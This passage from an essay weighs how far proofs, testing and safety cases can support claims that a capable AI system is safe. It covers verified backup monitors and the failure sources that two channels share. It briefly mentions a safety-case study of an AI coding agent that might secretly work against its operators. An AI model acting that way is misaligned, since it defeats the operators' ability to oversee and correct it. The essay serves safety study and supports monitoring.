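One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the company had overestimated the risk. That is often true of ordinary estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and could rise by far more. Another objection is that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the risks cancel. That reply doesn't apply to switching on a very capable machine with a faulty goal, because there is a plausible mechanism for harm.

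Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance they are wrong and the company's figure should stand, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### How often careful arguments fail

Nobody knows how often safety arguments are flawed, so Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other careful work. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained mistakes.

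None of these was a machine-checked proof, and a proof checker would prevent many such mistakes. But Ord and colleagues expect errors in the general theory behind an argument and in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, as well as in the calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. A machine-checked calculation from the same model would have given the same wrong answer.

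A safety report for a particle collider had a similar problem. It put the risk that the collider would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the report calculated. (The chance of error doesn't accumulate this way across the steps of a machine-checked proof, but these steps included judgements about physics.) The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap. The report treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

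A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The physicists who assessed whether a later collider could make dangerous black holes argued that any black holes would evaporate. They also gave arguments that would still apply if that was wrong, including one based on the observed ages of dense stars. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed and fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Two proofs about the same specification of values do not fail independently, because an omission from the specification would undermine both.

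### What testing can show

Testing avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require a model of how the system works. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below p, we need this chance to be at most 1%, which takes about

n = 4.6 / p

trials without a failure. (The 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100. The number of judgements needed to check a specification of values grows in the same way as the tolerated error rate falls.)

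Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes 46,000 trials, which is often practical. But aircraft makers need much lower rates. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) derives their target from a fleet of 100 aircraft, which might fly about 10 million hours in its lifetime and might have 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure. If none of these failures is to happen in that time, each kind must be rarer than about once in a billion hours.

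Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. The time falls only if the system acts rarely and testers can simulate each action quickly. For a system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. A machine that acts on human values might also make important decisions only occasionally, but nobody can simulate how people will feel about the results that quickly.

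Running several programs and taking a majority vote does not avoid the problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance. Butler and Finelli add that people who test such a system for 100 years and see no shared failures could still overestimate its reliability several hundredfold if they assume that the versions fail independently.

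Tests also have to resemble real use, and somebody has to recognise a failure. Recognising one is easy when a reactor fails to shut down, but may be hard when a machine gradually makes people less free.

### A verified backup

Proof can support stronger claims than testing can, but only if we can express its value as a probability. The statistician Bev Littlewood introduced a way to do this, which Rushby describes. A program is *perfect* in this sense if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. If a program is simple enough, an assessor can give a probability that it is perfect. Only an imperfect program can have a critical failure, so the chance of one on a given occasion is no higher than the chance that the program is imperfect.

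Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use this to combine a complex component with a simple one. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems could shut down the reactor. One was a program of about 100,000 lines, too complex for anyone to claim it was free of faults. The other was much simpler and used no software.

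Let p_A be the chance that the complex component, A, fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the chance that the simple component, B, is imperfect. The reactor fails to shut down only if A fails and B is imperfect. If we assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does, then

P(the whole system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

We can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs in this way, because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. But perfection is a property of B as a whole, so if we know p_A and p_B, seeing A fail once doesn't change the probability that B is perfect.

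The result depends on several conditions:

- Either component must be able to make the system safe without the other.
- The components must share as little equipment as possible.
- p_B must include the chance that B's specification is wrong.
- The assessor's doubts about A must not also be doubts about B.

The last condition rarely holds completely. If A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault that affects both components. The bound becomes

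C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

With C at 1 in 100,000, p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 would make their product a thousand times smaller but would only halve the total, because C stays the same. This is why British assessors often reject any claimed probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Such shared faults happen. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of the pumps was producing the right commands but couldn't send them, yet under the aircraft's rules it still counted as the healthier of two computers. A separate monitor detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored it because one of the computers still counted as working under the rules. Littlewood and Rushby trace both failures to the same mistake about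 what makes a computer healthy.

An AI system could have a neural network as A and a verified monitor as B. This should work well if B's task is to cut the power when a temperature gets too high. But if A and B both follow the same specification of values, anything missing from it is a shared fault. If there is a 10% chance that something important is missing, the bound can't fall below 10%, no matter how reliable the network is or how good the proof about the monitor is.

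Use without failures can raise the probability that B is perfect. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, proposes a way to model this. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that B is imperfect, and thinks that an imperfect B would fail once in 1,000 uses. After 5,000 uses without a failure, the 10% falls to less than 0.1%. But if an imperfect B would fail only once in 10 million uses, the chance of imperfection stays at almost 10%. The bug in binary search was of this kind, because it appeared only with a list that hardly anyone had.

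### Adding up the sources of failure

The table applies this reasoning to a short verified program, such as a sorting routine, and to a machine with a proof that it acts on a short specification of values. The percentages are illustrations, not measurements, and readers can substitute their own.

| What could be wrong | Short verified program | Short specification of values | What lowers the chance |
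|---|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts a false proof | 0.01% | 0.01% | Use on many unrelated proofs |
| The proof relies on an assumption nobody noticed | 0.1% | 1% | Fewer assumptions |
| The machine model or world model is wrong | 1% | 30% | Feedback |
| The specification misses something important | 1% | 50% | Brevity, up to a point, and feedback |
| Later changes make the proof out of date | 1% | 20% | New checks after each change |
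| At least one of these | about 3% | about 72% | |

The bottom row assumes that the problems occur independently. Without that assumption, the total is still at least the largest entry in its column and at most the sum of the column's entries. That puts it between 1% and about 3.1% for the program, and at 50% or more for the specification of values.

The 50% is the most debatable figure. The audit of Formal Conjectures found an error rate of at least 14%, and the rate for specifications of values is probably higher. But even at 14%, the total would be about 52%. Rushby also concludes from recent aircraft accident reports that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, which supports giving this row a lot of weight.

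A perfect checker and a perfect proof would reduce the total for the specification of values only from 72.3% to 72%. Brevity helps mainly with the specification, because readers can examine every clause. For values, it stops helping when further shortening means leaving something out or relying on an undefined word. Brevity doesn't make the world model more accurate.

Feedback can reduce the two largest entries by exposing mistakes, as it did with binary search and CompCert. But feedback works only if people notice a failure and can still correct it.

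Reversibility reduces P(X | not A), the chance that a flaw leads to catastrophe, without making an argument less likely to be flawed. Suppose a flawed specification of values has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe when nobody can correct the machine, and a 1% chance when people can. With the table's total of 72%, the chance of catastrophe is 36% without correction and 0.7% with it. A perfect specification in a machine that nobody could correct would still leave a 22% chance, because the world model could be wrong or the machine could change.

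### What a proof adds

Proofs are still useful under these figures. Suppose that without a proof, each system would have a 20% chance of a programming mistake, instead of the small chances in the first two rows. The short program's total chance of failure would then be about 22%, so the proof reduces it about sevenfold. For the specification of values, the proof reduces the total from about 78% to 72%, an improvement that would matter more if the other entries were smaller.

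In an online discussion, one alignment researcher treated formal verification as one of many kinds of test. On this view, researchers start with theory, refine it with experiments, and then build systems while tracking where reality departs from their models. They then run many tests, including proofs, each of which should be safe to run even if the system has bugs, as long as the earlier tests were right. For example, engineers could first prove that a robot's off switch works, then rely on it while testing how the robot behaves around people.

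The same researcher thought that a system might have a rigorous part that accepts proposals from a less reliable part only if they come with a proof of safety. The other person in the discussion agreed that researchers would need to be able to state theorems about very capable AI, but thought this was far from enough. He doubted that proofs about simpler systems could provide reliable guarantees about large models, partly because realistic assumptions about biased humans are hard to formalise. They disagreed mostly about how much proofs could contribute, and a proof can be worth having even if it reduces only part of the risk.

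Hatfield-Dodds also supports using many methods together, but thinks that a proof about an AI system often just moves the problem to the world model. He would rather people spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. For the specification of values in the table, he seems right, because that work could reduce the 30% and the 50%, while more work on the proof could remove only about 1%. For the sorting program, the proof is a much better use of the time.

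### Safety cases for AI

A *safety case* combines these methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument has to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A proof would be one piece of the evidence. Engineers already write safety cases for cars, medical systems and tall buildings, and some researchers want AI companies to write them before releasing their most capable models.

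*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI model can't give much help to people planning cyberattacks. It uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. The developer must then answer each defeater or change the system or the argument. The paper recommends that some reviewers come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

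Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a small part of the argument, which had seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component, because the doubts add up and 5% divided by seven is about 0.7%. With 100 components, each would need 99.95%. They expect even 99.3% to be very hard to reach when a component is a judgement about the future, such as what attackers will do with a model.

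Barrett and colleagues suggest asking a panel of language models for the probabilities, because this would make the figures easier for others to reproduce. However, the models could all share the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require. They still recommend the exercise, because looking for doubts improves the safety case even when the final number is unreliable.

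The requirement is less strict when several different arguments support the same claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes combining alternative arguments so that the conclusion depends on fewer assumptions. It applies its method to an AI coding agent that might secretly work against its operators, and to a future superintelligence. The ways the coding agent could cause harm are easier to list and guard against, while uncertainty about the superintelligence is much deeper.

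In Assurance 2.0, reviewers can also question whether the case has the right top-level claim. A proof could support the claim "the machine acts on this specification of values" with 99.9% confidence, but the safety case would need a separate argument that the specification is right.
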